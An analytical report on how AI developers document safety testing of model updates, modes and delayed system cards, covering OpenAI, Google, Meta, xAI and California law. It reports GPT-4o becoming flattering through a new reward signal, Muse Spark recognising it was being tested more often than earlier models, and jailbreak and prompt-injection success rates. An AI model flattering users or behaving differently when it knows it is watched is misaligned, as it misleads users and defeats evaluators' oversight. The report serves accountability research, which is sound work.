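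OpenAI made the April version by further training an existing base model, not by training a new one from scratch. It trained the model first on examples of ideal answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The April version had several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

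OpenAI did test the update before launch, in four ways:

- It ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some of them thought its behavior "felt" slightly off.
- It ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these focused mostly on harm by malicious users and on answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
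- It gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those to the old version. They seemed to like it.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because the scores were good, despite its testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

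OpenAI also did not announce the update proactively, because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". It did publish a one-paragraph release note, which BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reproduces. The note mentions better handling of memory and science problems, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that were supposed to make the model more proactive. It does not mention the flattery that users noticed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI had previously explained that its release notes were thin because it lacked research methods for tracking and describing subtle changes at scale.

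OpenAI's rules did not require a system card for the April update to GPT-4o. The company published system cards on its safety testing only "for big new launches", and its framework, then ten days old, covered updates that unexpectedly raised a model's capabilities. The April update made the model flatter people, which is not an increase in capability. It was also routine by OpenAI's standards, since the company had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, most of them changes to personality and helpfulness.

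A card would probably not have prevented the episode either, because OpenAI could only have reported the tests it had run, and those looked fine. A franker release note that disclosed the new reward signal and the testers' doubts would have been more useful, because users and outside researchers would have known what to look for. The case therefore gives little support for publishing a full card with every update, but it is good evidence that developers should not assume a change is small because they intended it to be.

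OpenAI more or less conceded that even a small update needs some explanation. It promised to announce changes to the models in ChatGPT "whether 'subtle' or not", and to include known limitations when it announced incremental updates. It also promised to let problems of personality, reliability and deception block a launch even when the other figures looked good, and to add sycophancy to its pre-launch tests. One of the lessons it listed was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Its promises to explain updates cover announcements, not cards.

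### Deep Think

A mode differs from an update because the developer may leave the underlying model unchanged and let it work longer. Google's Deep Think mode has the model pursue several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. GPT-5.5 Pro is a comparable setting, and OpenAI relies mostly on the results for GPT-5.5 for it.

The first public version of Google's Deep Think mode shows why testing a variant separately can be worthwhile. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) compares the mode with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions, compared with 21.6% for Pro. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it scored 60.7%, enough for a bronze medal, while Pro scored 31.6%, too low for any medal. Google judged these "exceptional differences" and ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests.

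Google's testing showed that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge about some weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear help, a threshold Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached. Google couldn't yet tell whether Deep Think had also reached the higher capability threshold, so it added safeguards as a precaution. Three months later it reported that further analysis showed the model had not. If Google had treated Deep Think as a setting of Gemini 2.5 Pro and relied on the earlier card, readers would have had the wrong result for the most dangerous area.

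Deep Think was more than a setting, though, because Google had also trained it with new reinforcement-learning techniques and high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. Readers can't tell from the mode's name how much of the gain came from training and how much from extra computation.

In a copy of Google DeepMind's index of model cards from 23 November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is the only Deep Think entry, although Google has released at least two later versions. Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it was giving safety testers access to the next version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, before subscribers got it. The Gemini 3 Pro card covers the results in two sentences, which state that the general safety tests and the dangerous-capability tests in Deep Think mode gave results consistent with "the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment". The word "original" suggests that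 Google added the sentences after the card first came out, but the index still dates the card to 18 November 2025. The two sentences give little detail, but readers can learn from them that Google tested the mode and which card applies to it.

The next version came on 12 February 2026, when Google announced a "major upgrade" to Gemini 3 Deep Think (9to5Google, 2026). Google AI Ultra subscribers got it that day in the Gemini app, and selected researchers, engineers and companies could apply for API access. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, includes benchmark scores and stories from scientists who had tried the mode, but no safety results and no link to a card. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi looked for safety results, found none, and quoted Nathan Calvin, who had asked whether he had missed the system card.

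The document came a week later under another name. On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and described it, in Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". It gives results for the mode in every area of Google's framework:

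- On weapons, Google found accurate and usable information but not enough detail at the critical stages, so the model stayed below the alert threshold.
- On cybersecurity, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google counted the cost of the extra computation. Even with a lot of computation it showed no greater ability.
- On manipulation, its best result at changing people's beliefs was the same as Gemini 3 Pro's.
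- On AI research, it cut the running time of one training script from 300 seconds to 47, against 94 for the human reference solution, but its average over all the tasks stayed below the alert threshold.
- On misalignment, it solved three tests of situational awareness (whether a model can work out facts about its own circumstances) almost every time. No earlier model had solved them consistently.

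So another document does cover the February upgrade, and the missing index entry is mostly a labeling problem. The document's cybersecurity result also supports the view that more computation does not always mean more danger. But the document still came a week late, and the model's name made the delay worse, because anyone who used the upgraded "Gemini 3 Deep Think" that week and looked for its card would have found the one for Gemini 3 Pro, a much weaker model.

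The scores Google published for all three show how much weaker it is. Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* now uses the newer name for the February version.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deep Think, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 31.1% | 77.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

The release Google presented on 12 February as an upgrade to a mode was largely the first release of a new model. On the puzzles, 46 of the 53.5 points came from the new underlying model and 7.5 from the mode. On the expert questions, the new model accounts for about seven of the eleven points.

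Google's framework at the time required a new assessment when a later version performed materially better, and Google did one. The card doesn't give dates for the tests, so Google may have finished them before 12 February, in which case it could have published the results with the model.

### One report for the whole family

In April 2025 a Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that the company would release its more complete safety report "once per model family". Google had put the same rule in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models in a family tend to have similar training data and safeguards, so one long report can spare readers a lot of repetition.

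Kevin Bankston objected that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those it adapts for coding or cybersecurity. He pointed out that such a version can behave very differently from the original model. The GPT-4o case gives his worry some support, since further training of an existing model was enough to change its character.

Google has not done what Bankston feared, at least with its cards, since its index has separate entries for specialized models such as Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and several for robotics and audio. Timing was another weakness of the rule. The report on the Gemini 2.5 family came out in June 2025, and Deep Think, the member of the family with the most worrying weapons result, followed on 1 August. Under a strict reading of the rule, Google would not have had to publish anything more, but it put the full results in Deep Think's own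 card.

With Gemini 3, Google moved its dangerous-capability results into separate framework reports, which have been rare. At the end of July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still linked to only one, for Gemini 3 Pro. Argon's 217-page report followed in October.

| Model | Card on index | Where Google reported dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | In detail, in its own card |
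| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Full framework report |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Relied on the Gemini 3 Pro report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Summary in its card, with a reference to the Gemini 3 Pro report |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Summary in its card, with a full report promised "shortly" |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Full safety and security report |

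The entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro is the least satisfactory. Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail on its evaluations, but that report is three months older and can't contain results for the final version of the newer model. Readers can learn about Google's methods from it, but not how Google reached its conclusions about 3.1 Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi called the card thin, though he was glad that Google had run the tests and provided at least a summary.

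Relying on a flagship's report also becomes harder to justify as the smaller models improve. Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, so Google could reasonably rely on the Pro results in December 2025. By August 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the Flash model did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at situational awareness and had reached the alert threshold for weapons, which neither 3 Pro nor 3.1 Pro had done. Some of the experts who tested it obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of two attack scenarios. Google still judged it to be below the capability threshold because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly.

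That finding came from what looks like a routine update. Google described Gemini 3.7 Flash as based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose card had appeared 23 days earlier. For the training data, architecture and safety policies, it referred readers to that card. If Google had done the same for the dangerous-capability results, the public would not have known about the weapons alert.

### Addenda

A developer that doesn't publish a full system card can still publish an addendum, as OpenAI has done for several versions of GPT-5. The four-page *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, dated 12 November 2025, is a good example. GPT-5.1 Instant is the more conversational model, and GPT-5.1 Thinking reasons for longer.

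OpenAI said at the start that the safeguards were largely those in the GPT-5 card, and then reported new scores for both models. The main test uses difficult conversations modeled on real ones, in 13 categories such as harassment, violence and self-harm, and the score is the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the scores are much lower than they would be for ordinary use. It also tested resistance to jailbreaks and responses to harmful images. Two of the 13 categories, mental health and emotional reliance, were recent additions to its standard tests. The first covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the second covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Both are close to the behavior that OpenAI had failed to test for in April.

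GPT-5.1 Thinking scored worse than GPT-5 Thinking in some categories. Its score fell from 0.815 to 0.747 on harassment, from 0.883 to 0.839 on hateful language, and from 0.976 to 0.936 on images related to self-harm. OpenAI disclosed these as regressions and said it was working on them. It also mentioned a small decline on sexual content, from 0.906 to 0.895. It did not comment separately on the larger fall on sexual content involving minors, from 0.953 to 0.901, but the figures are in the table.

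OpenAI added early measurements from a trial with real users, and these didn't always match the test results. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the difficult test conversations but better in live use, with high statistical confidence. Both results can be true because the test conversations are long and begin with bad answers from past models, unlike most real conversations.

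The last part, a single paragraph on dangerous capabilities without any scores, is the weakest. OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk in biology and chemistry, and said that tests of near-final versions showed no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or self-improvement. This is reasonable for an update three months after a full card, at least for biology and chemistry, where OpenAI kept the safeguards for High risk, but readers have to take the cybersecurity judgment on trust.

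In June 2026, Anthropic documented Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, in one card, so it didn't need an addendum. This works well for variants released at the same time. It also covers a change that capability scores would miss, because removing a safeguard can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

Addenda become harder to follow as they accumulate. The one for GPT-5.2, released a month after GPT-5.1, already referred readers to two earlier cards. With each new addendum, the last complete account is further out of date, and readers have to work out for themselves how much the model has changed in total.

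### Small changes that add up

Suppose a developer promises to repeat its full tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, the figure in Anthropic's policy until February 2026. The developer then releases a series of updates, each with 1.4 times the effective compute of the one before. After five updates, effective compute has grown by a factor of 1.4⁵, or about 5.4.

| Update | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the last fully tested model |
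|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.96 times |
| 3 | 1.4 times | 2.74 times |
| 4 | 1.4 times | 3.84 times |
| 5 | 1.4 times | 5.38 times |

If the developer compares each update with the last fully tested model, the fourth update comes close to needing the full tests and the fifth needs them. If it compares each update with the previous version, no update ever needs them. After ten updates, the model would have about 29 times the effective compute of the one described in the card, and the developer could still truthfully say that every change had been small.

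A developer can get nearly the same result by letting a quick check count as a test. If it runs one on the third update and treats that version as its new starting point, the fifth update is only 1.96 times that version, and the full tests are postponed again. Anthropic's rule prevented this by comparing each model with the last one that had the full set of tests. A rule that relies on the developer's judgment, like Google's current one, can work just as well if the people applying it go back to the original assessment each time, but outsiders usually can't tell whether they do. Some laws now use the phrase "substantially modified", which raises the same question of what to compare a model with.

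The baseline matters just as much for behavior. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum makes this unusually clear because it lists scores for GPT-5.1 Instant beside those for two earlier versions of GPT-5 Instant, from August and October 2025.

| Test | August version | October version | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
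| Sexual content | 0.782 | 0.951 | 0.917 |
| Violent content | 0.829 | 0.953 | 0.938 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.683 | 0.850 | 0.976 |

GPT-5.1 Instant is safer than the August version on all five rows, and its mental health score is more than three times as high. It is slightly worse on four of the five than the October version, which people had been using for weeks. OpenAI could have published either comparison alone, and every figure would have been accurate. It published both and said in the text which scores had fallen.

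For ordinary content safety, Google's cards give only changes from an earlier model, so they don't allow this kind of check. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, violations in text answers rose by 1.17 percentage points compared with Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Google judged the two models similar overall. That may well be right, because its reviewers found that most of the apparent failures were false alarms or minor. But Google also warns that the figures in one card are not directly comparable with those in earlier ones, since it keeps improving the tests. A reader therefore can't add up the changes across cards to see whether small losses have become a large one.

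## The report will come later, or no reason is given

A developer that promises a report later doesn't dispute that it owes one. In April 2025, for example, Google told Fortune that the documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro were forthcoming. This reason is easier to defend than the others because it doesn't depend on the meaning of a word like "public" or "frontier", and developers usually keep the promise. But it doesn't explain why the model was ready before the report.

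Sometimes a developer gives no explanation. xAI has released several versions of Grok with no model card on the day of release, and apparently did not say why.

### Unfinished tests or unfinished writing

Developers who call a late report "forthcoming" seldom say whether they are still testing the model or have finished testing and are writing up the results.

A developer that is still testing a model it has released did not know how dangerous the model was at release, which breaks any rule that tests come first. OpenAI's beta framework had such a rule in effect, because it allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards, which requires scoring them first. Meta, Google and xAI all published clearer versions of the rule in 2026. Under its looser framework of spring 2025, Google could have admitted that its tests were unfinished without admitting a breach,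 but few developers could do that now.

A developer that has finished testing has kept to the rule and only has to explain the delay in writing up the results. Staff do have to make the results readable and remove details that would help an attacker. But the people who approved the release presumably saw some account of the results, so the developer could publish a short version of that account at launch and a longer one later. The EU's rules make some allowance for late reports, but the voluntary promises and the developers' own frameworks don't mention any such allowance.

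One argument for releasing a model before its report is that testing never finishes, because developers keep watching how people use the model, trying new attacks and repeating old tests. OpenAI and Meta both described their work this way when they released models ahead of their reports. Ongoing testing is a good reason to update a report later, but the developer decided to release the model based on the results it had at the time, and it can publish those.

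Another reply is that a report written in a hurry may contain mistakes, and a wrong safety figure could do more harm than a missing one. The best evidence for this is that xAI corrected two of its model cards within a week of publishing them in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's deep research

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. A user asks a question, and the system spends five to thirty minutes searching the web, reading what it finds and writing a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. The launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), reports a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions. That was about twice the score of the next-best OpenAI model in the comparison, partly because deep research could search the web and run code during the test.

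At first only ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use it, for up to 100 queries a month. OpenAI said this was because each query took a lot of computation. It didn't vet these users, so anyone who paid $200 a month could use the product, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, where access began on 5 February. OpenAI expected to add Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, "in about a month" if its safety checks continued to go well.

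In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that deep research could invent facts, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumors, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. The next day, it updated the post to say that it had put the early version of o3 through safety tests and internal reviews and rated it a medium risk. It said it had also tested the additional risks of web browsing and added new safeguards, and that it would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users".

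OpenAI kept that promise by publishing its *Deep research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. Willison (2025), a software blogger, noted that day that Plus subscribers were getting access, with 10 queries a month. OpenAI rated deep research medium risk in all four categories of its beta framework. The card also covers risks such as prompt injection, loss of privacy and the system's ability to run code.

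Unfinished testing evidently did not cause the delay. In the full *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI says it ran its safety tests and framework evaluations before Pro users got access. The 3 February update fits this account, since OpenAI could hardly have given a rating without those tests.

But OpenAI didn't say it needed time to write the card, either. It tied the card's publication to the number of users, which makes this partly a limited-access reason. Watching how a small group uses a product is a sensible way to decide when to offer it to more people, but it doesn't justify telling the small group less. A Pro subscriber who used deep research on 4 February faced the risk of prompt injection just as a Plus subscriber did three weeks later. OpenAI had told Pro users that it had added safeguards, but not what they were or how well they worked.

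Two days after publishing the deep research card, OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 as a research preview and released its system card the same day. GPT-4.5 was probably easier to document, because OpenAI had found little new risk in it, while deep research could do things that ChatGPT's ordinary models couldn't. Those abilities may explain why the deep research card took longer to write, but they also meant that users needed it more. In July 2025 OpenAI combined deep research with a tool that controls a web browser, and published a separate card for the result, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

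### Meta's Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit Meta had set up the year before. Fortune (2026) reported that the model was competitive with the leading models on many tasks, based on Meta's own benchmarks.

On the same day, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. In a post about it, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company promised to deploy models only when they met the framework's standards. It also introduced the Safety & Preparedness Report, which would contain its risk assessments, test results and reasons for releasing a model, along with any limitations it was still working on.

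In its launch-day post, Meta listed the report on Muse Spark among the things it was presenting "today" and described its contents in the present tense, so a reader would have assumed that the report was already out. But the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. The title page doesn't mark it as a revision, so the report very probably came out after the model. Meta gave neither a later date nor a reason for a delay in the post.

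Meta had finished its tests by launch. It says the report covers the evaluations it ran before deployment and the evidence behind its decision to release. It also says that an outside team found a handful of working jailbreaks and that Meta fixed most of them before launch. Meta therefore only had to explain the delay in writing the report. It is more than 150 pages long, so 20 days is not an unreasonable time to write it. Anthropic published a longer one on the day it released Claude Mythos Preview, but by then it had been using the model internally for six weeks.

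Meta's launch-day post was more reassuring than its report. In the post, Meta wrote that its results showed "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". In the report, it explained that it couldn't rule out that the model without safeguards would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. It therefore rated the unprotected model "high risk" in that area, and concluded that the safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Both statements can be true, but the public had to wait 20 days to learn how much depended on the safeguards.

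The report also contains results that let readers judge the safeguards for themselves. Meta tested Muse Spark alongside three competitors:

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology requests refused | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Attempts to get help with cyber misuse that succeeded | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| General jailbreaks that succeeded, with an attacker who adapts over several turns | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
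| Prompt injections that succeeded on the first attempt | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Muse Spark did best on the first two tests and worst on the last, so Meta doesn't seem to have held the report back to hide bad news. Meta also points out that the prompt-injection test assumes the model can use outside tools connected to a user's accounts, and users couldn't connect such tools to Muse Spark at the time.

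Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark for Meta, found that it recognized it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which affects how much weight readers should give the other findings. Meta later found an effect on behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. In its launch-day post, Meta had written that its evaluations "confirm" that the model lacked the autonomy to pose serious risks of escaping control. Meta hadn't yet told outside researchers about the model's test awareness, so they couldn't ask how far it weakened that claim.

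Meta has continued to write these reports. The next, its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), is dated 3 June and covers a variant that Meta thought might amplify the model's existing abilities. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July (Fortune, 2026) and documented it in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. The April delay may have happened because that report was the first of a new kind, though Meta hasn't said so.

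### Grok 4

xAI's record is harder to judge because the company has said so little about it. These are the main Grok releases from mid-2025 to mid-2026 for which xAI's cards can be compared:

| Model | In public use | Date on the card | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 August 2025 (last updated) | None from xAI; an adviser said it had run tests |
| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None in the card |
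| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | None in the card |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None needed |

When xAI released Grok 4, it published no system card and didn't say whether one was coming. Fortune asked the company whether a card existed or would appear and got no answer, Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). She noted that earlier versions of Grok had also come out without public safety results.

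Safety researchers at two competitors publicly criticized xAI that month. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, had been reluctant to comment because of his employer, but he called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*). He complained that there was no card and no information about dangerous-capability tests, and that Grok would give advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. He thought it unclear whether xAI had done any safety training.

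Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He acknowledged that OpenAI and Google also had problems with safety reporting, but argued that, unlike xAI, they at least assessed their models before release and documented the findings.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied on X that it was "false" that xAI had run no dangerous-capability tests. He gave no results and did not say whether a card would follow. He disputed Marks's claim that xAI hadn't assessed the model, but did not address the complaint that it had documented nothing. Hendrycks has an interest in defending xAI, as Barak and Marks have in criticizing it, and nobody outside the company could settle the matter without a document. Marks publicly wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results showed a need for additional safeguards.

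xAI answered the last of these questions in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, 34 days after Nolan's article. That is the date of the last update, so an earlier version may have existed. xAI called Grok 4's biology skills the "area of highest concern". On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the API version scored 47%, compared with 38.4% for human experts. On a test of solving practical virology problems, the API version scored 60% and the Grok app version 71%, compared with 22.1% for the experts. xAI stressed that these scores measure knowledge and that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more risk, but it still installed filters to block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

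The card doesn't show whether Hendrycks was right about July. xAI gives no dates for its tests, and it says that it evaluated the versions "now available to our customers", meaning the August ones. Those versions had a new protection, because xAI had put its refusal policy into the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation). In xAI's test, this reduced the share of harmful requests that Grok 4 answered to almost none. Barak's complaint about chemical weapons could therefore have been right in July and out of date by August. Hendrycks's claim is still plausible, since a company that could report such a range of results in August had probably begun testing some time earlier.

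The delay also makes one of xAI's own standards look less meaningful. In its framework of 20 August, xAI required its models to lie less than half the time on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time. xAI may have chosen the limit long before it had the score, but outsiders can't tell because the framework and the model card have the same date.

xAI was more open about Grok 4's visible misbehavior. Users had noticed that the model sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on politics. It also searched the web when people asked for its surname, and so picked up a meme in which an earlier Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained both problems publicly, changed the system prompt and published the changes on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It could evidently explain the model quickly when it wanted to.

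### Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5

xAI published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) on 7 April 2026 and noted in it that the model was already available to the public in its web and mobile apps. It didn't give the date of release, so readers can't work out how long people had been using the model without a card.

The earlier card was still a fair guide to weapons knowledge. xAI found the two models broadly similar on chemistry and biology tests, with scores of 54% and 55% in virology, for example. But on a standard prompt injection test, attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded 33% of the time, while xAI had reported 2% for Grok 4 on the same test in August. xAI may have used different settings, since the Grok 4 figure came from a version with the protective system prompt, and the new card doesn't compare the two figures. Even so, a customer who relied on the old figure could have badly underestimated the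 risk.

xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, made its clearest promise to test before release in the case of Grok 4.5. Its framework had made evaluations a precondition for public release since 30 June 2026, and it launched the model eight days later. Axios' *Scoop: Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) describes a model for coding and office work that Musk compared to Anthropic's Opus models. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, an article on a site that seems to use AI writers, criticized the company for releasing it with no model card or safety results. This was accurate at launch, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed, dated 14 July.

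If xAI kept to its framework, it had the safety results by 8 July and took six days to publish them. It may have spent some of that time comparing its model with competitors' models. The card includes GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison on AI research tasks from xAI's own engineers, and OpenAI didn't open that model to the public until 9 July. Unless xAI had early access, it ran that comparison after its own launch. Such comparisons help customers choose a model, but xAI could have added them to a safety report that was already out.

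### Cards that needed correcting

Those comparisons were also misleading. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing and exploiting known software flaws, xAI's first card gave Grok 4.5 80.4%, GPT-5.5 73.7% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 0.0%. xAI noted in a footnote that Opus had refused to take part. On 20 July xAI published a revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (SpaceXAI, 2026) and replaced the competitors' scores with those from their developers' own cards, using results without safeguards where it could. Opus 4.8 now had 78.1%, and two stronger models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared above Grok 4.5. For the six days before the revision, readers could have got the impression that Grok 4.5 was well ahead of its competitors at hacking.

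xAI seems to have introduced a new mistake in the same revision. In the first version, Grok 4.5 scored 85.3% on a test of multi-step web research and Opus 4.8 scored 84.8%. In the revised version they scored 38.4% and 40.7%, which are exactly the figures that the card gives for the two models on an unrelated test of predictions from databases. In August xAI went back to the original numbers, so the change was probably a copying error.

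xAI had a card ready when it released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, a date that 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026) also gives for the launch. This was the same company, working with a model from the same family, five weeks after it had needed six extra days. Five days later it revised SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) and listed the changes at the front, including corrected results for hacking requests, self-harm and honesty under pressure. These corrections are more serious than a competitor's score, because customers may rely on such figures when they decide whether to put a model in front of the public.

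So the worry about haste has some basis, but it supports careful checking more than waiting. xAI fixed most of the known errors within a week, and it introduced the web research mistake in the revision, after it had had extra time. By contrast, people used Grok 4 for more than a month before xAI published the results that had led it to filter questions about weapons. The list of changes in the Grok 4.6 card also lets readers see which figures to distrust, while the revised Grok 4.5 card had no such list at the front.

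Publishing a card promptly also helps customers. The Grok 4.6 card gives results for both the old and new models, so customers could see at launch that the upgrade was mixed. In the card's corrected version, the success rate for standard jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but on another jailbreak test, StrongREJECT, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Dishonest answers under pressure rose from 0.67% to 1.90%. All of these rates are low, and some of the differences may be chance, but a company running a public chatbot would want to know about them before switching.

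### What outsiders can check

Outsiders could check most of OpenAI's one-paragraph update about deep research on 3 February 2025. OpenAI said it had rated the model a medium risk and would publish the system card when Plus subscribers got access. Three weeks later, it gave them access and published the card, which showed the same rating. If OpenAI had opened access without a card, or had published a different rating without explanation, critics could have pointed to the update.

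xAI gave critics of Grok 4 nothing like this. Since it asserted no fact, nobody could ask whether the fact was true or whether its rules made it an exemption. Outsiders could only compare the release with others and wait for documents, which is how most of xAI's record has come to light. Nor could anyone say that the Grok 4 card was late, because xAI had never said that one was due.

Hendrycks's post came closest to giving a reason. It contained one claim that could in principle be checked, but he was writing as an adviser, and xAI has never published the test dates that would confirm it.

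A developer may find it safer to give no reason than a weak one. Google's word "experimental" gave British lawmakers something specific to attack, and OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model invited people to compare its benchmark scores. If critics pick apart every stated reason and lose interest when a developer says nothing, developers will learn to say nothing. So developers deserve some credit for giving a reason, even a poor one.

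xAI still drew criticism, though. Google's critics argued mostly about when it would publish its results and who had tested the model, while xAI's critics doubted that it had done any safety work at all, and xAI had given them no evidence that it had. Customers may also hesitate when a developer stays silent. Osmani, an engineer who thought Grok had improved markedly, wrote that he would like xAI to publish its safeguards and how it governs them, because people could then adopt the model with fewer reservations.

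In July 2025, xAI could have answered most of these doubts in a paragraph as short as OpenAI's, stating when it ran its tests, what it had found in biology and when it would publish the model card.

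## Which reasons the law accepts

Since 1 January 2026, a developer that launches a large new model without a safety document may be breaking California law. The European Union has had rules for such models since August 2025, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, which drew much of the criticism in 2025, came out before any of these rules applied. A developer that gives the same reasons today has to fit them to legal definitions, though it still has some say over one of those definitions.

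### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The law covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

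This definition does not depend on how a model ranks against others. A model above the threshold stays a frontier model after its competitors overtake it, and a very capable model trained with little compute may never be one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently falls below the threshold, and GPT-4.1 probably does too. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that California may then need more legislation.

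The law is less clear about a small model that a developer trains from scratch on a larger model's answers. The count covers changes to "a preceding foundation model", and a new small model isn't obviously a change to the large one. If the larger model's training doesn't count, the small model could inherit many of the larger model's abilities and still be exempt.

Outsiders usually can't check the count. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it still fits frontier models. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

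Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The release doesn't have to be public, so giving access to a single partner counts unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Sending a model to an outside testing group like METR is therefore not a deployment.

That exception helps a developer with a real test program, but it is harder to apply to partners who use a model for their own work. Google's Fairwind partners, for example, could use Gemini 4 Argon to defend their systems. Google also wanted their feedback and could argue that getting it was the main purpose, but that would be harder to argue for more than 650 organizations than for ten testers.

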